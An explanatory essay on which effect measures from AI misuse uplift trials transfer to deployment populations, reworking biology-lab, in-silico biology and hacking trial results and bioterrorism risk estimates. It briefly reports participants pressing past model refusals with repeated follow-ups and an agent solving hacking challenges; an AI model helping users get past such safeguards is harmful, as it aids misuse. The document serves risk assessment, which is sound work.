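# Risk Difference and Risk Ratio in AI Misuse Uplift Trials: Which Measure Carries Over to a Deployment Population

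## What an uplift trial measures and the ways to summarise it

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how often people complete a task with and without access to an AI model. Researchers have run such trials on software development, legal work and customer service. The trials that bear on AI safety use tasks that are harmful or dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves legitimate and malicious ends. AI developers and governments draw on the results when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

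The simplest uplift trial yields two success rates, which can be compared by subtraction or division. If 10% of participants succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the risk difference is 20 percentage points and the risk ratio is 3. But the released system will have different users, and perhaps only 2% of them would succeed without it. Adding 20 points to that rate predicts that 22% would succeed with the model, while tripling it predicts 6%. We can't tell from the trial's two success rates which forecast is more accurate, or whether either is close.

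### How the trial works

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND means any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute has in mind bad actors carrying out real-world harm. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The guidelines cover randomised trials that measure the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 practitioners of such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement.

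The design comes from medicine. Experimenters recruit participants and randomly assign each to one of two arms, one with the model and one without. Randomisation should spread skill and motivation roughly evenly across the arms, so a gap in success too large for chance to explain is the effect of access. Fifteen of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had this form. The median study had 110 participants, which is not many if successes are rare.

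*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large uplift trial. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on practical laboratory tasks, 77 with language models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. Each task had a measurable, numerical success criterion. Assessors did not know which arm a sample came from, but participants knew their own arm. Paskov and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid because people can tell when they are talking to a chatbot, so part of any effect may come from what they expect it to do for them.

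Some studies have no pass mark. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had experts grade written plans on numerical scales. They counted an increase as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. This rule is workable, but an average grade does not measure the share of people who succeeded. Risk ratios and odds ratios need an outcome that either happens or does not, so calculating one from graded plans requires first deciding which grade counts as success.

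The control arm usually keeps internet access. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cite a definition of uplift studies that compares AI access with "status quo tools" such as internet search. Gupta and colleagues likewise define uplift relative to public tools and gave their control group a search engine. Keeping AI out of the control arm's internet access takes some effort. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of on the network and on the devices, including the AI summaries on search pages, but 4 of the 76 people in the control arm still reported occasional use. Some of the studies in the interviews also gave the control arm access to human experts or other software. "Without the model" therefore always means "with whatever the control arm had", so success rates measured with different sets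 of tools are not interchangeable.

There is a case against summarising an uplift trial in one number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial run of its own protocol, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour. It also argues that regulators do not currently face a go/no-go choice that needs a single answer. The first point is reasonable advice for researchers who want to learn how people use these systems. The second is harder to accept, because Gupta and colleagues list published safety frameworks from five large developers that tie deployment to risk thresholds, and applying a threshold requires a result to compare with it.

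### Four measures from one table

The vocabulary comes from epidemiology, where risk is the proportion of people in a group who experience an outcome during some period. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* adds that this proportion can be read as a probability, and that epidemiologists use "survival" to mean not experiencing the outcome, even when the outcome isn't death. In an uplift trial, "risk" means the chance of completing the harmful task, although the participant would call that a success. It does not mean the chance of a catastrophe, which would also depend on how many people try and what happens after they succeed.

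Baseline risk, or p0, is the probability that a person of a given kind completes the task without the model. Assisted risk, or p1, is the same probability with access to it. Take an invented trial with 100 people in each arm:

| | Completed the task | Did not complete it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the model | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Internet only | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Here p0 is 10% and p1 is 30%. The risk difference is p1 minus p0, or 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is p1 divided by p0, which is 3. The failure ratio, which epidemiologists call the survival ratio, is the failure rate with the model divided by the failure rate without it. That is 70% over 90%, or 0.78. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds of success are 30 to 70 with the model and 10 to 90 without it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second,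 or 3.86.

Now suppose a second analyst takes the same table and treats failure as the event of interest.

| Measure | Formula | Counting successes | Counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p1 − p0 | +20 points | −20 points |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 3.00 | 0.78 |
| Failure ratio | (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | 3.86 | 0.26 |

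When the analyst counts failures instead of successes, the risk difference changes sign but keeps its size. The odds ratio becomes its inverse (1 divided by 3.86 is 0.26), so it carries the same information either way. The risk ratio changes from 3 to 0.78 rather than to its inverse, 0.33. This new figure, the failure ratio, is a separate measure that can't be calculated from the risk ratio alone. "The model tripled the chance of success" and "the model cut the chance of failure by 22%" describe the same 200 people, but the first sounds much more alarming. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, note that people usually see this asymmetry as a drawback of the risk ratio and the odds ratio's symmetry as an advantage.

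Odds ratios are symmetric but still hard to interpret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with AI access as 4.16 times more accurate and gives an odds-ratio interval for that figure. It also reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 is consistent with an odds ratio, and multiplying a baseline risk by it would overestimate the risk with AI access.

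### Sheps and the choice of what to count

The argument over which of these numbers to use goes back at least to 1958, when Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, published "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Sheps asked whether to "count the failures or the successes" and whether to compare them relatively or absolutely. Different answers can give very different impressions of the same treatment, and she thought there could be good reasons for preferring one.

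Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, reconstructs Sheps's reasoning from two examples, the polio vaccine and smoking. If the vaccine never gives anyone polio, the proportional fall in polio cases is the share of would-be cases that the vaccine prevented. The proportional rise in healthy people has no such meaning, since most of them would have stayed healthy anyway. If smoking never saves a life, the proportional fall in survivors is the share of would-be survivors whom smoking killed, while the proportional rise in deaths has no clean interpretation. The denominator should therefore be the people whom the exposure could have affected.

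An AI model that helps people complete a task changes the outcome for people who would otherwise have failed. In the invented trial, 90 in 100 people would have failed without the model, and 20 of those 90 succeeded with it. That is 22%, or one minus the failure ratio. Sheps's rule therefore favours the failure ratio for uplift, although "three times as likely to succeed" is the more obvious description. Huitfeldt traces the same arithmetic to a formula that predates Sheps, which W. S. Abbott proposed in 1925 for judging insect sprays.

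This reading assumes that access to the model never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded alone. The matching assumption is fairly safe for a vaccine but less so for a chatbot. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants wrong answers on one of the laboratory tasks, and a person who would have found the right method in a video might follow the wrong one instead. If that happens, a net gain of 20 means that the model enabled more than 20 people to succeed who would have failed alone, and the 22% becomes a minimum.

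Practitioners never settled on Sheps's answer. According to Huitfeldt, standard handbooks tell clinicians to multiply a patient's baseline risk by the risk ratio, but statisticians have long been uneasy about this, partly because the product can exceed 100% (tripling a baseline risk of 40% gives 120%). Some philosophers of medicine want absolute measures always reported. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows Sheps's title, uses causal models and finds that her preferred measure stays the same from one group of patients to another only under certain biological conditions.

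### Strata, standardisation and what it means to survive it

A trial's success rate is an average over different kinds of people. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and no released system has a user base like that. The deployment population is the people whose use of the released system is being assessed. A stratum is a subgroup of people who are alike in some stated respect, such as training in the field. Standardisation keeps the success rates the trial found within each stratum and recomputes the overall result using the deployment population's mix of strata. It assumes that novices in the trial are representative of novices outside it.

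Suppose half the people in each arm of the invented trial were novices and half had training, and nine in ten users of the released system are novices.

| | p0 | p1 | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6.0 | 0.90 | 6.7 |
| Trained people | 18% | 48% | 30 points | 2.7 | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| Whole trial | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 | 0.78 | 3.9 |
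| Deployment population | 3.6% | 15.6% | 12 points | 4.3 | 0.88 | 4.9 |

To ask which measure "survives" standardisation is to ask one of three things, and the answers differ.

Collapsibility can mean that the population value is the average of the stratum values, weighted only by population shares. The risk difference has this property. If it is 10 percentage points in one stratum and 30 in the other, it is 20 in an evenly split population and 12 when nine tenths of the population is in the first stratum. The risk ratio does not have this property, because the plain average of 6.0 and 2.7 is 4.3, while the ratio for the whole trial is 3.0. It can still be recovered as a weighted average if the weights also include each stratum's baseline risk. The same is true of the failure ratio if the weights also include each stratum's baseline chance of failing. The odds ratio for the whole trial, 3.9,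 is lower than the odds ratio in either stratum, so no weighted average of the two can produce it.

"Survives" can also mean that a published figure stays the same in another population. In the invented example none of the four does, and even the risk difference, which recombined neatly, falls from 20 points to 12. In real data a measure sometimes does hold. Colnet and colleagues give figures on blood-pressure treatment and stroke in which the risk ratio is 0.6 for patients at both mild and moderate baseline risk, while the risk difference is 0.6 of a point in one group and 8 points in the other. But that treatment makes its outcome rarer, and Sheps would have picked the risk ratio in that case anyway, so the example is poor support for using the risk ratio on uplift.

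In the remaining sense, a figure carries over if whoever acts on it would make the same decision after standardisation as before. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* sets out a proof by the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Jacob Stegenga that a choice between two treatments depends on whether the risk difference exceeds the extra cost divided by the benefit at stake. A risk ratio of 2 is compatible with a difference of almost nothing or of 50 points. The same paper objects that a decision-maker needs the difference in the target population, and that applying a suitable ratio from the trial to a baseline measured in that population may be a better way to get it. In the invented example, suppose the developer withholds any model that adds more than 10 points. Standardisation lowers the difference from 20 points to 12, so the developer still withholds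 the model. A colleague who instead carried over the trial's risk ratio of 3 would apply it to the new baseline of 3.6%, report a gain of about 7 points, and release the model.

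## What the published uplift trials show on each scale

Even within a single trial, risk difference and risk ratio can rank tasks differently, as they do in two biology studies published in February 2026. Each study's headline ratio also needs careful reading.

### A laboratory trial with few successes

Hong and colleagues ran their trial of 153 novices for Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. From June to August 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks:

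- micropipetting, or measuring out very small volumes of liquid
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive over several generations
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much RNA a sample contains

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, chosen because together they model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and could try each task as often as they liked.

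The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including ones released during the trial. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before randomisation, so the arms differed in access to the models but not in training.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), far fewer than the researchers had planned for. The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −9.9 to 6.9, so a gain of more than about 7 points is unlikely. The risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. With the same nine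 successes, the difference looks fairly precise, but the ratio looks too imprecise to be of much use.

The researchers committed to estimating a difference in proportions before they learned who was in which arm. The abstract gives both completion rates but sums up the overall effect as "an approximate 1.4-fold increase", and the main chart plots a risk ratio for every task. Emphasizing the ratio affects which number people remember and reuse, but not the significance test, which checks only whether success is related to the arm.

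The 1.4 comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing the results. It combines all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, it gives 1.32. This is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also draws on the separate tasks, most of which favoured the AI arm. The public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the rounded interval around the 1.32, 0.69 to 2.4, as the best estimate of uplift for the average novice.

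The risk ratio for a "typical" task depends on how hard that task is. The model is a logistic regression, which works in odds, and the researchers converted its output to risk ratios. An odds ratio of 1.6 becomes a risk ratio of 1.54 if the baseline risk is 6.6%, as it was for RNA quantification, but only 1.20 if the baseline is 55%, as it was for cell culture.

The table below compares the tasks. The success rates are from Active Site, the differences and risk ratios are from Hong and colleagues, and the failure ratios are calculated from the same counts.

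| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.81 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.70 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 1.03 |
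| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.93 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.96 |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.01 |

Cell culture has by far the largest risk difference, but two other tasks have higher risk ratios. RNA quantification has the highest ratio and the smallest difference of the four tasks on which the AI arm did better. Baseline success rates explain most of this disagreement. More than half the control arm succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. For RNA quantification, the maximum was about 15. Ranking by failure ratio gives a third order, with cell culture first and micropipetting, which has the lowest risk ratio of the four, second.

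None of these orders is established. The intervals for cell culture and RNA quantification overlap on both scales, and the RNA ratio is based on 8 successes against 5 in the control arm. Two more successes in the control arm would have cut the RNA ratio from 1.58 to 1.13, but the cell culture ratio only from 1.25 to 1.19. So the task with the highest ratio is also one of those with the least trustworthy ratios, as one would expect when successes are rare.

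The evidence of a real effect is strongest for cell culture. Across all 153 participants, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded, a difference of 17.2 percentage points and a ratio of 1.28 (P = 0.025). This second result is only suggestive, because having a model may have influenced who kept attending and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average, a benefit that final success rates don't measure.

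The tasks weren't independent either, because participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. If everyone followed that rule, 14 of the 53 people who passed cell culture with models went on to produce virus (26%), compared with 9 of the 42 who passed without them (21%). The risk ratio for virus production, 1.54, is then the cell culture ratio of 1.25 multiplied by 1.23 for the remaining step. Risk ratios multiply across successive steps, but risk differences don't add. The 1.23 does not come from a randomised comparison, though, because the models may have helped weaker participants pass cell culture, so the people who reached virus production may differ between the arms.

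Changing the pass mark changes both the risk difference and the risk ratio. The researchers lowered the mark for virus production after the trial, but before they knew who was in which arm. They also recorded an easier milestone for each task. On RNA quantification, 18.2% of the AI arm and 9.2% of the control arm reached the milestone, a difference of 9.0 points and a ratio of 1.97, both higher than for full success. On cell culture, the difference in reaching the milestone was 10.9 points and the ratio was 1.17, both lower than for full success.

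### Biology questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports much larger gains. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Participants worked entirely on computers, answering questions or writing code for eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They had up to 13 hours for some problems.

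The study used a different design for each of its two groups of novices. The first group was ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English and psychology. The researchers call this group "non-STEM", although two of its members had studied computing. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 novices had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work on coding problems with or without models, and most did one problem each.

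Ten people produced most of the answers. Alternating them between conditions controls for differences in ability, but it isn't random assignment, and ten people are a weak basis for generalising about novices.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Without models | With models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Share of answers fully correct | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 |
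| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Share of answers fully correct | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" coding problem | Mean score, probably pass or fail | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 | 4.7 |
| ABC-Bench, "Evasion" coding problem | Mean score | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
| Long-Form Virology | Average grade | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.92 |

Of the two question sets at the top of the table, the Virology Capabilities Test has the higher ratio, but the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has the larger difference. The paper's introduction mixes up these scales. It calls the human pathogen result the "most extreme case" and describes it as an increase of about four times, but the ratios for the virology result (5.4) and the Fragment problem (4.7) are both higher. Fragment also has a larger difference, so the human pathogen result is not the most extreme on either scale.

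The ratio of 5.4 is also sensitive to a few answers. The virology test had 60 questions, each answered by about two participants. If half of the answers came from people working without models, their score of 5.1% amounts to about three correct answers. Two more correct answers would have lowered the ratio to roughly 3.3 but reduced the difference by only about 3 percentage points.

The baseline is that low partly because participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, so someone who understood most of a problem but missed one statement got no credit. The researchers also measured partial correctness by counting how many changes would turn an answer into the right one, and people with models did better on that measure too. But giving partial credit would probably have raised the baseline and shrunk the fivefold ratio.

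Motivation could have a similar effect. Most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff with no performance bonus, and participants could stop once they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had only a search engine. If people without models gave up sooner than a determined person would, the measured baseline is too low and the ratio too high.

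Only the table's scores for the two question sets are clearly proportions, and they are proportions of answers, not of people. A 5.1% chance of answering a virology question correctly therefore can't be read as the chance of completing a harmful task. The Fragment scores equal one sixth and seven ninths, which would fit one success among six people without models and seven among nine with them. Those groups total 15, which matches the roughly 15 people who attempted each coding problem, so these scores may be success rates, but from a tiny sample.

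Nobody in either condition scored on the Evasion problem, so the difference is zero, but the ratio is undefined because it divides zero by zero. This is a drawback for people who want to use the ratio on very hard tasks, where a control arm with no successes is quite likely.

Long-Form Virology is the only benchmark on which people without models did slightly better, although the gap was not statistically significant. Its scores are average grades, so dividing one group's score by the other's does not give a risk ratio. The researchers gave every human participant the key scientific paper, so participants did not have to do the searching that a model might have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the final section and had to grade it on seven criteria instead of ten. I would not read much into this result in either direction.

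### Why "4.16 times more accurate" is misleading

The abstract of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives a headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) without specifying the type of ratio. The figure behaves like an odds ratio, but anyone who reads only the abstract will take it for a ratio of success rates.

The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives a success rate of 18%, and a baseline slightly under 5% gives the reported figure of just over 17%. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, the success rate with models would have been about 21%.

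An odds ratio converts to a risk ratio once the baseline is known:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)

With a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a risk ratio of 3.6. If the baseline is treated as exact, the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for the odds ratio becomes about 2.4 to 5.3 for the risk ratio. The still impressive result could fairly have been reported as "about three and a half times as accurate".

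Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio causes a moderate error at a baseline of 5%, because odds and probabilities are close when success is rare. The error becomes serious when success is common in either arm. On the Fragment problem, the risk ratio is 4.7 but the odds ratio is 17.5. The comparison group succeeded one time in six, so the risk ratio could not have been higher than 6.

It is harder to establish how the researchers arrived at 4.16. The statistical appendix describes the models for the qualitative part of the study, which coded participants' notes for things such as confidence and error correction, and reports those effects as differences in percentage points. It has no equivalent description of the accuracy model, so we can't tell how the researchers weighted the eight benchmarks or accounted for the same ten people each answering many questions.

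The 5% baseline is about equal to the virology score, the lowest score above zero in the column for people without models, so a plain average over all the answers would probably be higher. The 5% and 17% may therefore be regression estimates for a typical person facing a typical question, rather than the share of all answers that were right. If so, the odds ratio is also specific to that typical case. Odds ratios are not collapsible, so the odds ratio for all the answers together would usually be closer to 1.

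### Results for people with different expertise

A deployment population will include people with far more skill than these novices. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, experts without models scored 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, in 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with models scored higher on both tests, though they had up to an hour and a half.

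No experts worked with models, so there is no uplift figure for them, but their baseline scores show that models can't multiply experts' scores by as much as they multiplied novices'. Multiplying the experts' virology score by the novices' ratio of 5.4 gives 121%, and the same calculation on the human pathogen test gives 123%, both above the maximum of 100%. Adding the novices' differences instead gives 45% and 62%, which are possible scores, though that isn't evidence that they are correct.

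*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND divided 157 participants equally between an arm with AI models and an arm without. Participants attempted three chains of hacking problems, each representing a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

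RAND's summary gives these gains without the success rates behind them, so we can't calculate the risk ratios. Even so, the point estimates probably favour novices on both scales. A risk ratio equals one plus the risk difference divided by the baseline, so the novices' 18-point gain produces a higher ratio than the technical participants' 5-point gain unless the novices' baseline was at least 3.6 times as high. It would be very strange if novices had been that much better at hacking without help.

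The failure ratio could still reverse the order. Suppose 10% of novices and 80% of technical participants finished the chain without AI. Among those who would otherwise have failed, the models would have helped 20% of novices (18 out of 90) and 25% of technical participants (5 out of 20) to finish. Ruling this out would require the baselines.

These comparisons use point estimates, and Aguirre and colleagues describe their uplift estimates as generally not statistically significant. They treat the larger gain among novices as limited evidence. The speedup was also larger among novices, who completed challenges 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants, but these results were not statistically significant either. The speed comparison includes only participants who completed a challenge, and AI may have changed who did.

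The models' safeguards were also working in this trial, unlike in the laboratory trial. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models as companies released them. The assisted risk should be higher for the same models without safeguards, but the trial can't show how much higher.

OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 is a reason not to assume that novices always gain most. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on planning tasks. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.25 for the students, though the effects were not statistically significant. These are grades, so they yield no risk ratio or risk difference, and GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest.

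Hacking competitions offer larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges on the training platform Hack The Box. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 441 of 958 human teams (46.0%) and 87 of 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight (72.5%) solved one or more. The difference is 26.5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.6. Hack The Box gives the second rate as 73.3% rather than 72.5%.

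Hack The Box also reports that AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams solved 16%, which it advertises as a 70% higher solve rate. The difference is only 11 percentage points, but the ratio is 1.7. A vendor choosing the most impressive figure would report the ratio for this outcome and the difference for the other.

Neither figure is a trial result, because teams chose whether to compete with AI. According to Help Net Security, the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and shrank at higher ranks. That seems similar to the pattern in the RAND trial, but a team's rank depends on how many challenges it solved, with or without AI, so it does not measure skill beforehand. Comparing low-ranked AI teams with low-ranked human teams therefore does not compare people who started with the same ability.

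The RAND figures are already out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs by itself, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The test had no control arm, and the challenges had no active defenders. But the results suggest that anyone able to install the agent could now complete these particular tasks.

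If assisted risk is close to 100% for everyone, the risk difference and risk ratio depend almost entirely on the baseline. A novice with a 2% chance of success alone gains about 98 percentage points, a risk ratio of about 50. A technical user with a 40% chance gains about 60 points, a risk ratio of about 2.5. The failure ratio is about zero for both. An assessor would hardly need a trial to estimate how often people succeed with the model, but would still have to find out how often they would succeed without it.

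## Describing the deployment population and its baseline risks

Before applying a trial result to a deployment population, an assessor has to decide who belongs to that population, how to divide it into strata, and what its members would use if the model did not exist. These decisions can triple the estimated baseline risk.

### Who belongs to the population

A hypothetical system has 100,000 users, of whom 90,000 are novices and 10,000 have training relevant to a harmful task. One in 1,000 novices and six in 1,000 trained users attempt the task. The safeguards stop two thirds of the novices who try but only a quarter of the trained users who try, because trained users are better at making a request look legitimate.

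| Population | Novices | Trained people | Share with training | Baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 3.6% |
| People who attempt the task | 90 | 60 | 40% | 8.4% |
| Attempters who get past the safeguards | 30 | 45 | 60% | 11.6% |

The baselines use the invented trial's assumption that 2% of novices and 18% of trained people succeed without assistance. With that trial's assisted risks, moving from all users to attempters who get past the safeguards raises the risk difference from 12 to 22 percentage points but lowers the risk ratio from 4.3 to 2.9. The same model can therefore look more dangerous on one measure and less dangerous on the other when the population changes.

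People who attempt the task are a better starting point for defining the deployment population than all users. All users are easier to describe because developers have their account records, but almost none of them will ever attempt the task, so their chance of completing it has little bearing on misuse.

Whether to narrow the population further depends on how the trial handled safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched the models' filters off, so their assisted risk applies to people who get past the safeguards. RAND left the safeguards on in its hacking trial, so its assisted risk already includes people whom the models refused. That risk applies to everyone who makes an attempt, and applying it only to those who got past the safeguards would count the safeguards' effect twice.

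*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research nonprofit GovAI, gives rough real-world estimates of this kind. It models attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The first three columns below are Righetti's estimates. The last two follow from them if the attempt rates hold for everyone in each group.

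| Group | People worldwide | Success in the laboratory without AI | Attempts per million people per year | Share of all people | Share of attempters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.07% | 2% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 | 9% | 23% |
| Others with enough money | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 | 91% | 76% |

The average baseline is about 0.2% across all these people and 0.6% across the attempters. PhDs are a tiny share of both populations but account for about half of the laboratory successes expected without AI. The attempt rates are very uncertain. Righetti's intervals for the two more educated groups run from one-tenth to ten times the central estimate.

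### Choosing the strata

A characteristic is worth stratifying by if it predicts success without the model or changes how much the model helps, and if its frequency differs between the trial and the deployment population. Training usually meets both conditions. Righetti divides people by education, partly because good data on it exist, but acknowledges that wealth or personal initiative could be used instead.

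Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so a participant's savings could not affect the result. Outside the trial, many people could never afford the equipment. Righetti leaves these people out of the population, which is simpler than giving them a stratum with a baseline risk near zero and loses little.

Persistence may matter as much as training. In a survey that Righetti draws on, the median respondent put a science graduate's chance of making an influenza virus at 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti estimates that only 8% of those who put in one month would continue for a year. A baseline for "science graduates" therefore means little without a stated amount of effort, and an eight-week trial can't supply the baseline for a year of effort.

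When the control arm has no AI, skill with AI models affects the assisted risk but not the baseline. In the laboratory trial, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, so volume of use is a poor measure of skill. A better stratum might be people who have already used a model to finish a long practical project, but an assessor would need to know how common such people are among attempters.

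### What "without the model" means

Hong and colleagues compared access to AI with access to the internet without AI. In 2025, the internet without AI was a reasonable stand-in for what people would use without the models. For a model released at the end of 2026, most people's realistic alternative is another model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that assessors should judge open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by their "marginal" risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives, including closed models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the same view. It considers the added risk minimal if a release only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare releases with those existing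 capabilities.

The choice of comparison can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose 2% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 10% with an existing free model, and 12% with the new one. The new model adds 10 percentage points and multiplies the success rate by 6 compared with the internet alone, but it adds only 2 points and multiplies the rate by 1.2 compared with the free model. A later model can provide almost no marginal uplift, on either scale, on the hacking challenges that an ordinary AI agent solved for less than $20 in April 2026.

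A baseline that includes other models also keeps rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially if developers judge each release only against existing models. Under a hypothetical rule that blocks any release adding more than 5 percentage points to novices' success rate, five releases in a row could each add 4 points and pass, taking the rate from 2% to 22%. The risk ratios would be 3.0, 1.7, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, so under a rule based on ratios, each 4-point increase would count as less serious than the last.

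The same recommendations distinguish between models that a developer can withdraw, such as closed models, and those it can't, such as models with open weights. This suggests including in the baseline only models that would remain available even if regulators or developers acted to restrict access. It also suggests reporting uplift against two baselines, the best of those models and no AI. The first comparison shows how much this release changes the risk, and the second shows how much AI as a whole has changed it. Quantitative risk models often use the second baseline. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines its baseline as attackers who make negligible or no use of AI.

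Other models won't raise everyone's baseline equally. Someone who can set up an open-weight model and remove its safeguards gains more from it than someone who can't. Once the baseline includes other AI models, skill with AI predicts success even without the new model, so the strata have to account for that skill.

### People the trial left out

Overlap requires the trial to include people from every stratum of the deployment population. Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, so their trial has no results for trained users, and reweighting cannot produce any. In the invented system above, such a trial would cover 90% of all users but only 40% of the attempters who get past the safeguards.

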